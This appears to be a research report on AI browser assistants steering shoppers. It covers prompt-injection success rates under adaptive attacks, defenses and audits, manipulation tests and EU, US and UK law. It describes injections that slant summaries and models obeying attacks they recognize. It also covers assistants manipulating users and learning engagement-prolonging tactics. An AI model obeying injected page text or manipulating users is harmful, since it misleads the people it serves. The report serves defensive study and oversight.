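Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened after the system passed the conversation to an older model, as it does with some sensitive subjects. Zero successes in 110 scenarios is impressive, but the true rate could still be almost 3%. After reducing the rate in an earlier test to 1.4%, Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

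Chen and colleagues got much worse results for some of the same models because they let the attacker adapt after failed attempts. Across 1,024 tasks with each of seven models, injections with the original wording succeeded in no more than 4% of tasks. They then had other AI models rewrite each failed injection based on what the target did, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 92.87% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

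Sonnet 5 failed in 2 of 110 scenarios in Anthropic's test and in almost a third of tasks in Chen and colleagues' test. Anthropic's testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while Chen and colleagues adapted each attack to the model they were testing. They also tested the models without Anthropic's auto mode, so their result doesn't show how often such attacks would work on Claude in Chrome.

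The adaptive test is probably closer to what a determined business could do. A mattress maker can subscribe to the same assistant as the shopper, ask it about the company's page and edit the page until the company likes the answer. Attackers are also improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that every model tested was significantly less resistant to more capable attackers.

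Other recent results are mixed. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon seems to be much harder to attack than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The security company PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach*, its test of office tasks, as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

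A provider can also scan pages for injections before the assistant reads them. The best general model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. A small detector they trained for this wrongly flagged only 1.35% when it read a page's source code. But if injections are as rare as in the public archive, that detector would give about eight correct warnings and 13,500 false ones per million pages, and few users would keep reading them.

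Models can also follow injections that they recognize as attacks. Chen and colleagues separately asked each model to classify the pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had classified that injection as an attack in the separate test.

Separating trusted from untrusted text helps somewhat. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, models followed 3.9% of injections when given a page as plain text and 1.1% when given its source code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden from human readers. Part of this drop occurred because some models failed to process long pages at all.

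### Limits on sites and actions

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to assistants. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content had entered the chat. With no sites on the list, the assistant could contact any site. With one, it could contact only that site. With two or more, it could contact none, because there would be no way to tell which site had influenced it.

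This rule would prevent most thefts of a user model, since a page that hijacked the assistant couldn't make it send private data from one site to another. It would also be inconvenient, because an assistant that had read three mattress makers' pages couldn't order from any of them. The shopper would have to start a new chat with only the chosen shop in it. She would still be choosing on the basis of the first chat, so if one of the three pages had biased the comparison, it could still influence what she bought.

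User confirmation has a similar gap. If an injection makes the assistant try to order a mattress the user never asked for, she can refuse. If it makes the assistant recommend the wrong mattress, she will probably approve the order, because it matches the recommendation she has just read. Trail of Bits also suggests showing users the exact text that goes to the model, including text hidden on the page, but it expects people to accept long documents without reading them.

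### Why slanted summaries get through

Chen and colleagues measured attacks on answers and attacks on actions separately. The table shows how often the rewritten injections succeeded at each.

| Model | Changed the answer | Caused an action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.86% | 83.51% |
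| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.00% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.00% | 91.41% |

All seven models were more vulnerable to attacks on their answers than to attacks on their actions, and the gap was largest for the two most resistant models. This may be partly because an answer is easier to change. One wrong sentence is enough, while sending a message or editing a file can take several correct steps.

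Actions are also easier to check than summaries. If the shopper asks for a summary and the assistant tries to send an email, a classifier can flag the email as unrelated to her request. A slanted summary matches her request, doesn't contact another site and doesn't need her approval, so a safeguard that checks only actions won't block it.

A safeguard also can't simply reject summaries that leave things out, because every summary does. If a page gets the assistant to mention the 100-night trial but omit the $99 return fee, the summary could be identical to one in which the assistant left out the fee by mistake. The benchmark doesn't show how often such subtle attacks could succeed, because Chen and colleagues had to define each attack's goal precisely enough for software to check whether it had been met.

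They could also compare each attacked page with a copy that was identical except for the injection. A provider with such a copy could summarize both versions and look for differences, but on a live website it has only the page the mattress maker published. It could remove suspicious passages and summarize the rest, though that works only if it can already recognize the injection.

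## Which technical measures could limit or reveal steering?

To use the mattress shopper's browsing against her, a provider would have to collect it, let it affect what she reads, and keep her from noticing. Technical measures can interfere with each step. But limiting data collection will not stop all steering, because chatbots in the book-shopping experiment steered people despite having almost no information about them.

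### Running the assistant on the user's computer

Running the assistant on the user's device can keep browsing data from the provider. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes such an assistant, built as a Firefox extension. It records the user's search queries, the results she clicks and the time she spends on each page, and stores these records in her browser. A small neural network uses them to predict what she will do next, such as opening the third result or rewording her query. A language model with about 2.7 billion parameters, also running in the browser, turns the prediction into a written suggestion.

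The network starts with general patterns from old search logs. Each time the user accepts or discards a suggestion, it updates its parameters, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha f_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which the researchers set to 0.01. The feedback $f_t$ is +1 if the user accepts the suggestion and −1 if she discards it. Accepting a suggestion therefore makes the network more likely to predict the same action in similar situations, and discarding it makes the network less likely to do so.

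Eighteen people from a university used the extension on their own laptops for three weeks. It made no suggestions in the first week. In the other two, participants accepted 36.4% of its suggestions, and their average search session fell from 6.8 queries to 5.2. But every participant got suggestions in those two weeks, so the drop could also have come from easier searches or from people giving up sooner. The evidence that the network adapted to its users is better, because the researchers tested the network on the last fifth of each person's actions, which it hadn't learned from. It predicted 38.7% of them correctly, compared with 31.2% for the better of two versions that hadn't adapted.

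This privacy meant fewer features. The extension didn't record page content, and it offered search suggestions but couldn't carry out tasks. Even on a powerful laptop, the model generated only about nine tokens (roughly seven words) per second, so a 400-word comparison of mattresses would take about a minute. Zerhoudi and Granitzer didn't compare it with a cloud assistant, so the study doesn't measure how much quality a user would give up.

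Outsiders can inspect an assistant's traffic, as the UC Davis team did with other extensions, to check whether it keeps data on the device. Zerhoudi and Granitzer also published their code.

### Why a local assistant can still steer

The extension's learning rule rewards any suggestion the user accepts, whether or not it was good for her. A developer could change the rule so that $f_t$ is +1 when she buys something, and the assistant would then learn which suggestions lead her to buy. The developer could also ship the assistant with instructions to favor mattress B. Steering requires a goal from outside, but it can happen without any data leaving her laptop. A local assistant might even have more data, because people may be more willing to show it their bank statements.

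Local processing makes steering harder. If the provider can't combine one shopper's reactions with other people's, its system has to learn from her alone, and it could take hundreds of tries to find small differences in what persuades her. Researchers can also copy a local assistant, give the copies different browsing histories and ask each the same question thousands of times. With a cloud assistant, the provider could change the model halfway through the test.

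### Showing the assistant less

Most agentic browsers rely on the cloud, but users and developers can still limit what reaches it. With per-site controls, a shopper can hide her bank or a mattress shop from the assistant. A researcher can test such a control by opening a hidden site and checking what the browser sends. The control doesn't hide what the shopper reveals elsewhere, for instance by asking the assistant about mattresses.

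A short retention limit is much harder to verify. An outsider might catch a failure if the assistant mentioned something it should have deleted, but only the provider, or an auditor with access to its servers and backups, could confirm that no copies remained. The limit also has to cover conclusions drawn from the data, which Atlas's seven-day limit did not.

If a user can inspect her memories, she can judge whether each entry is right, but not whether the list is complete.

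Developers can also give an agent only the information it needs for a task. *SPILLage* (2026) studied what shopping agents reveal to the websites they visit. An agent that has read the shopper's emails about her divorce might type "mattress after divorce" into a shop's search box or click only on mattresses for one person. A filter on typed text would catch the search but not the clicks.

Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* tested three OpenAI models in two agent programs on 180 shopping tasks, in 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay. The agents revealed irrelevant personal information more often through their actions than through what they typed. Telling them to protect privacy wasn't enough and sometimes made the problem worse. When the researchers removed the irrelevant information beforehand, the agents' success rate rose by up to 17.9%.

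That figure is the best result, and people removed the information by hand. Software would sometimes delete something useful or miss something private. The models are also old now, and Brave makes a competing browser with its own assistant. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that an agent always needs more data to do a better job. A filter on the shopper's laptop would keep the information from both the provider and the shop, while a filter on the provider's servers would keep it only from the shop.

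### Limiting how the provider uses the data

A provider could keep memories out of the ad system and rank products only by the needs the user has stated. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers doesn't go this far, because memories can still inform ads.

Memories could still reach the ad system through the assistant's answers. Suppose the shopper asks for a mattress, and the assistant's answer mentions her sore back, which it has stored in memory. An ad system that reads the conversation would then receive that detail, even without access to the assistant's memories. The provider could prevent this by letting the ad system read only what she wrote herself.

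An outsider can test part of this separation by changing an account's memories and checking whether its ads change. An auditor would need the provider's code and logs to confirm that no other route exists.

A provider could also let the assistant use a person's preferences, such as liking a firm bed, but not her inferred vulnerabilities, such as approving more purchases late at night. Many facts can be either. An assistant that knows a shopper is in debt could leave out mattresses she can't afford, or offer her an expensive payment plan when she is most worried about money. A rule about what the assistant may do with a fact would therefore work better than a list of forbidden facts.

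Deleting labels such as "gullible" from a user's file may not be enough. The models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to target vulnerable people even when the descriptions of those people contained no such label. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using a classifier to check an AI's messages for manipulation. It might catch an invented stock shortage, but it couldn't detect from the text that the system had held back a true recommendation until 11:40 at night. They also point out that manipulation often accompanies good reasons, as when a fitness coach cites real health benefits while shaming a client about their body.

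Outsiders can create accounts for invented users who seem vulnerable and test whether an assistant exploits their vulnerabilities. An auditor inside the company could also check which stored facts the assistant received before each answer.

Finally, a provider could stop rewarding its assistant for sales or for how long people use it. The GPT-4o episode, in which training on users' ratings probably made flattery worse, suggests that the choice of reward matters, but it doesn't show how much this change would help. The provider would also have to ignore sales and usage time when choosing which version to release, since it could otherwise just keep the one that sells more.

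This limit is the hardest for outsiders to verify, because many different rewards could produce the same answer. An auditor would need to see how the company scores answers in training and why it chose each version for release.

### Comparing paired accounts

Outsiders can look for steering by comparing accounts that differ only in their browsing history. Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant hides return fees from impulsive buyers. She creates 200 accounts and randomly gives half of them a history of slow, careful purchases and the other half a history of quick purchases from countdown sales. Both histories include the same mattress reviews and the same signs of a sore back and a $900 budget. She then has the assistant on every account summarize a mattress review she wrote, which mentions the $99 return fee.

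She has to keep everything else the same, including the subscription, country, device, settings, account age and wording of the question. She also needs to test both groups at the same time, in case the provider updates the model.

The assistant may answer the same question differently each time, so anyone testing for steering first needs to measure this random variation by comparing answers from two groups of accounts with identical histories. If the groups often differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the setup. For example, the provider may be testing different versions of the assistant on different accounts.

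Suppose the fee is missing from 30 of the 100 summaries for careful shoppers and 50 of the 100 for impulsive ones. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With 20 accounts per group, the same percentages would be weak evidence of a difference. The UC Davis audit, which also used an invented user, ran each test only three times.

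Small differences require far more accounts. By the rule of thumb used earlier for persuasion profiles, detecting a gap of 5 points around an average of 40% takes about 1,500 accounts per group. Asking each account several times helps, but only up to a point, because some of the variation is between accounts. If each account gets *k* separate chats, the number of accounts per group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\left(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k\right)}{d^2}$$

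where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between accounts, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between chats within one account, and *d* is the gap to detect. If these variances are 0.04 and 0.20, ten chats per account would reduce the requirement to 384 accounts, but no number of chats would bring it below 256. The assistant may also remember the earlier chats, which would change the history under test.

The auditor should choose her main outcome in advance. If she checks twenty unrelated features of the answers, she should expect about one to look statistically significant by chance.

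Even a clear difference doesn't prove steering, because personalization is supposed to give different people different answers. The assistant may have inferred that the quick buyers never return anything and don't care about the fee. The auditor could try to separate these explanations by changing who pays, for example by advertising the mattress with the same provider and turning the campaign on and off. The table shows invented results for the share of summaries that leave out the fee.

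| Browsing history | Campaign off | Campaign on |
|---|---|---|
| Careful shopping | 30% | 32% |
| Impulsive shopping | 50% | 68% |

Ordinary personalization could explain the 20-point gap with the campaign off, but it can't explain the 18-point rise for impulsive shoppers when the campaign starts, because nothing about the shoppers has changed. With 100 accounts per percentage, the confidence interval for this rise runs from about 5 to 31 points, which would be good evidence that the campaign affects the summaries.

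To show that impulsive shoppers are affected more than careful ones, the auditor has to compare the 18-point rise with the 2-point rise. With 100 accounts per percentage, this 16-point difference could still be due to chance, so she would need about 400 per percentage, or 1,600 in total. Turning the campaign on and off would also reveal steering that affects everyone equally, which a comparison of browsing histories would miss.

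The method has practical problems. A small ad campaign may not reveal what a provider does for a large retail partner, and a provider might ban the test accounts or treat them differently from real ones. Using real volunteers would avoid fake accounts. Because volunteers' histories differ in many ways, the auditor could switch the browser's memory of each volunteer on and off at random and compare the answers.

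### Developers' manipulation tests

Some AI developers test how well their own models can manipulate people. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it tracks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a later test with 610 people in the United Kingdom. Some talked to a chatbot about an issue, and the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with arguments.

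On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards did. It wasn't significantly more effective than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google concluded that it was well below the level that would require extra safeguards. But Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, even when its only instruction was to help someone make a decision.

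*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided cards.

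In the policy conversations, the version with manipulative instructions used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its responses, and the version without those instructions used them in 8.8%. A company that told its assistant to favor mattress B might therefore get some manipulation without asking for it. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds about policy, so counting manipulative phrases would be a poor way to estimate how much the assistant influenced people.

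Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. They may have put people off, or the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting.

The chatbot was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A model that does poorly in a political test could therefore still be good at selling consumer products.

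These studies provide little evidence about an assistant that has months of information about its user. Participants had a chat of at least five turns, and Akbulut and colleagues describe no long-term memory or browsing history and leave highly personalized manipulation to future work. King (2026) announced the results in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writing that they don't necessarily predict behavior outside the lab and that Google DeepMind would study agents' abilities next.

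Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold, which Google calls exploratory, for manipulation that substantially changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and could cause severe, large-scale harm. Ordinary commercial steering falls far below this threshold. For example, an assistant that persuaded a million people to spend an extra $50 each on a mattress might never reach it.

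Developers have continued this kind of testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes independent external testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers the subject.

Outside groups have tested how readily models will try to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion nearly every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. In its newer results, GPT and Claude models improved, but Gemini got worse. Such tests don't show whether a provider uses a model to steer customers.

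### What a user can check

Links to sources are the easiest check to offer, but people rarely click them, as the data on Google's AI Overviews showed. Showing the original material next to the summary would probably help more, since customer reviews could undo the effect of a misleading summary in the Amazon experiment. Neither approach would reveal a review that the assistant never opened.

The shopper could also ask for an answer without personalization, perhaps in a chat with memory turned off. If the recommendation changes, the reason may be her history or chance. Suppose the assistant recommends mattress B 60% of the time and mattress A 40% of the time, whatever it remembers about her. Two answers to the same question would then differ 48% of the time. She would have to ask perhaps ten times each way to notice even a large effect, which is tedious by hand, but a browser could do it automatically.

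An unpersonalized answer leaves out useful facts, so a user with a sore back would have to mention it again. If the assistant favors the same mattress for everyone, the personalized and unpersonalized answers will both favor it.

A second assistant, from a company with no stake in the sale, could catch that. But if she only asks it for a recommendation, their agreement would be weak evidence. All three models in the mock shop favored products with an "Overall Pick" tag, so two assistants can easily make the same mistake. She would do better to give the second assistant the original review and the first one's summary, and ask which facts missing from the summary might put her off buying.

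The second company would then also learn what she is shopping for. A small model on her own laptop would avoid this, and comparing one summary with one review is a much narrower task than choosing a mattress. The Firefox study didn't test whether a model that small could make the comparison reliably.

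## What does the law forbid or require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have a law written specifically for assistants that learn what persuades their users. Broader rules on AI, personal data and unfair selling still apply, and three versions of the mattress purchase show how far they reach:

- **Tailored pitch:** The assistant uses the shopper's browsing history to predict that owners' comments will sell her a mattress better than laboratory figures, and that she says yes more often late at night. Everything it tells her is true.
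- **Hidden sponsorship:** The maker of mattress B pays the provider. The assistant's summary mentions the 100-night trial but not the $99 return fee, and nobody tells the shopper about the payment.
- **Engagement drift:** The provider trains the assistant to keep people using it. The assistant learns to raise a new doubt whenever she is about to decide, although no employee wanted that.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

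Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, if the technique materially distorts people's behavior, or is meant to, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, released as a draft in February 2025, explain each element of the ban. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, is dated July 29, 2025, and doesn't bind the courts.

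The hidden sponsorship probably involves a banned technique. The Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Every sentence in the summary is true, but the EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it.

The tailored pitch is harder to classify. The Commission's examples of manipulation include a system that uses someone's personal data to write messages so persuasive that they cause significant harm. But it also accepts that companies may use AI to personalize ads to people's preferences, so opening with owners' comments is probably lawful persuasion. Waiting until the shopper is tired is closer to another of the Commission's examples, in which an advertising system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced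 products when they are most likely to buy.

The engagement drift could also fall under the ban, because the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because these score well in training on human feedback. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation, provided the company took suitable precautions. Since the GPT-4o episode, a provider would have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee such side effects.

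The technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. An authority only has to show that this is likely. It would normally consider the average person in the targeted group, but the Commission allows it to consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalized. This matters for the tailored pitch, which may work on this shopper but not on the average one. The authority would still need evidence of an effect. For sponsored recommendations, it could cite the book experiment, in which persuasive chatbots changed the choices of about a third of participants. The evidence that personal data makes a message more persuasive is much weaker.

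Most cases about shopping would fail on the last element, significant harm. The Commission lists as factors the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the people are, but it says the effect on each individual must always be significant. If an assistant costs a million people $50 each, the ban may not apply, because no one person lost much. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

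Engagement drift could cause more serious harm than overpaying for a mattress. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent on it, and notes that psychological harm can build up unnoticed. An assistant that wastes a shopper's evening falls far short of this level of harm, but one that encourages a depressed user to confide only in it might not.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, but it still has to show distorted behavior and significant harm. Tiredness doesn't count as a vulnerability. The Commission says loneliness doesn't either, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it could still violate Article 5(1)(a). Serious debt may count, so an assistant that offers an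 expensive payment plan to someone who can't pay her existing debts is at greater risk of breaking this rule than one that sells a mattress to someone who is tired.

The Act doesn't cover research done before a product is released, so a developer can study manipulative techniques in the laboratory. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as when a provider compares two manipulative pitches on its customers.

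The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, changed some of the Act's deadlines, as Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) notes. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither change affects the rules on manipulation.

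### Personal data and consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies do with personal data, so it is most useful against the tailored pitch. It doesn't require anyone to prove significant harm. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as interests or behavior, and building a persuasion profile clearly fits that definition.

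A provider needs a legal basis for such profiling. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice largely rejected the company's arguments that it could use people's activity on other websites for personalized ads without their consent. An agentic browser can collect the same kind of data, so a provider that used it to choose sales tactics would probably need consent too. Consent must be specific and informed, and a shopper is unlikely to learn from a switch labeled "Personalize my experience" that the assistant will record which arguments persuade her to buy.

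The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including data about health, religion and political opinions. In 2024, the court held that even an order for non-prescription medicine from an online pharmacy can be health data. A question about which mattress suits a bad back may well be health data too, and a provider would generally need the user's explicit consent before using it to sell them things.

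The shopper can also ask for a copy of her data, and if she objects to its use for direct marketing, the provider must stop. These rights would help less against a model that stores no records of individual people, like the one trained on simulated users. The GDPR's protection against fully automated decisions applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it might cover a loan but would rarely cover a mattress recommendation.

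Another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service that person asked for. If the shopper asks for a summary of a review, the assistant has to read the review, but it doesn't have to search her browsing history for signs of what persuades her.

Refusing consent doesn't always stop data collection. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in IMDEA Networks' study of chat services, 80.8% of outside services stayed active after the researchers rejected optional cookies. Some of those services may be necessary, so the figure isn't a count of violations. Rijo also reports that Spain's data protection authority has asked for an EU-level review, though the request doesn't establish that any service broke the law. Under the GDPR, the authority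 in the country of a company's main EU office usually leads cross-border cases, so the Spanish authority often can't settle them alone.

These rules do little to address the hidden sponsorship, because a provider can leave the return fee out of everyone's summary without using personal data.

### Platform rules and consumer law

The EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive interface design, requires labels on ads, and prohibits ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data. These rules apply to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store users' content and distribute it to the public. They probably don't cover a private answer in a browser's side panel. An assistant that searches the web might count as a search engine. The largest search engines have other duties under the Act, but the rules on deceptive design and ad labels apply to platforms.

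The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law, applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, including foreign traders. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, even about a small purchase.

The hidden sponsorship violates this directive because a trader may not hide the commercial purpose of what it tells consumers. Leaving out the return fee could also be a misleading omission. The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes providing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. This ban may apply here too, since a list of mattresses recommended in response to a shopper's question looks a lot like search results.

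The directive could also apply to the tailored pitch if the assistant exploits a weakness. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission suggested that practices such as detecting a teenager's vulnerable mood and timing ads to it could amount to undue influence. Selling to a tired adult is a milder version of this. A violation would be hard to establish if the assistant only chooses which true facts to mention first and leaves out nothing important.

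### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace this directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. In some large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

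Article 10 would forbid all traders from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that this would close a gap in the Digital Services Act, whose similar ban covers only platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already regulate. A browser's side panel is presumably an online interface, but it is less clear whether the wording of a summary is part of the interface's design.

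The proposal does less to restrict sales pitches tailored to each user. Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data or on profiling of people the trader knows to be minors. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favored a wider ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

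Scholars and campaigners also differ on the proposal's new definition of vulnerability, which would include people in a situation "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, is more critical and points out that exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such states from behavior. The gravity requirement would probably exclude the mattress shopper at 11:40, even though that is when the assistant has an advantage over her.

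The proposal's most useful change for engagement drift may be its definition of a "transactional decision". According to Sibony and colleagues, it would confirm that the term includes continuing to use a service, so an authority wouldn't need to point to a purchase. Article 17 also covers addictive features, including some interactions with AI, but mostly requires companies to let people switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it could disrupt business models. An off switch works for autoplay but is a poor fit for behavior that a model learned in training, because there may be no separate feature to turn off.

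Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for consumers. When a consumer first uses such an agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a maximum price), or none. If the provider receives a payment for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask her to confirm, whatever she chose at the start. Christoph Busch, a legal scholar, considers this necessary to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents", according to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Busch had called for explicit rules on such agents in a paper covered by MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025).

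If the assistant orders mattress B for a commission, this rule clearly applies. It is less certain to apply if the assistant only writes a slanted comparison and the shopper then orders the mattress herself. In that case, an authority might have to rely on the general rules against misleading consumers. Even if the assistant asks for confirmation, the shopper would be deciding based on the slanted comparison.

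### The United States and the United Kingdom

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The hidden sponsorship fits this definition, since most people would want to know that a mattress maker paid for the advice. In *The Luring Test* (2023), FTC attorney Michael Atleson wrote that people should know if an AI is steering them toward a product because of a commercial relationship.

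The case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be even easier to make, because the FTC could treat a breach of their public promises about ads as deceptive.

A truthful tailored pitch is unlikely to be deceptive, so the FTC would have to show that it is unfair. It would need to prove that the pitch causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial, unlike the European Commission in its reading of the AI Act. The million shoppers who each lost $50 could therefore support a case in the US even if they couldn't under the AI Act. The provider would answer that shoppers can easily ignore a recommendation and that personalization helps them. The same test would apply to engagement drift. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including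 OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how their companion-style chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

About twenty states also have general privacy laws, which typically let people opt out of targeted advertising. OpenAI acknowledges that sharing identifiers to promote its own products on other companies' sites counts as targeted advertising under some of these laws.

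These opt-outs have gaps. Virginia's law defines targeted advertising as ads selected from a person's activity over time on unaffiliated websites "to predict such consumer's preferences or interests". It excludes ads based on her current search or request, so an ad that responds only to today's question about mattresses would escape the opt-out. The assistant's own recommendation may not count as an ad unless someone pays for it. A provider could also argue that a persuasion profile predicts how she responds to arguments and not what she likes, though a court might well reject such a fine distinction.

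There appears to be no federal statute specifically about ads in chatbots. The most important 2026 court decision on agentic browsers came in August, when the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity threw out the injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon under the federal anti-hacking law. The ruling makes it easier for shoppers to use an outside assistant in a shop that would prefer to exclude it, but it doesn't require the assistant's provider to put the shopper's interests first.

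The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading omissions and hidden advertising. These rules cover a summary that hides sponsorship, whether a person or an AI system writes it. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce them without going to court first, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### A duty of loyalty

The Legal 500 article, by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, describes the proposed EU rule on paid agents as a duty of loyalty. Scholars usually use that term for a stronger duty. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) argues that online companies, like doctors and lawyers, should have a legal duty not to use what they learn against their users, because people depend on them, tell them private things and can't easily check their work. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*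 (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, develops the idea. It proposes forbidding companies to design products or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

Rules based on consent and disclosure often let a provider act against the shopper's interests once she has clicked "agree" or seen a label. A duty of loyalty would forbid this even then, which matters because labels didn't cancel out the persuasion in the book experiment. A loyal assistant could still use the shopper's trust in owners' comments to explain why a mattress suits her, but not to sell her a worse one.

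Critics object that "best interests" is too vague. The shopper may want the cheapest mattress, while a more expensive one would be better for her back. It's unclear whether an assistant that pushes the expensive one for her own good is being loyal or paternalistic. In *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022), Hartzog and Richards address this vagueness by combining the general duty with more specific ones, including rules on personalization and on influencing people. Courts have also applied broad duties to trustees and lawyers for centuries, but judges in those cases can consult detailed professional standards, which don't yet exist for providers of AI assistants.

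The duty is clearest when a third party pays the provider a commission. An authority could ask whether the assistant's recommendation would change if the provider earned its commission on a different mattress. A narrower law could ban such commissions, as the UK has done since 2013 for financial advisers who recommend investments to ordinary customers. A ban would be easier to apply than a general duty, but it would not cover an assistant that prolongs conversations to sell more of the provider's own subscriptions.

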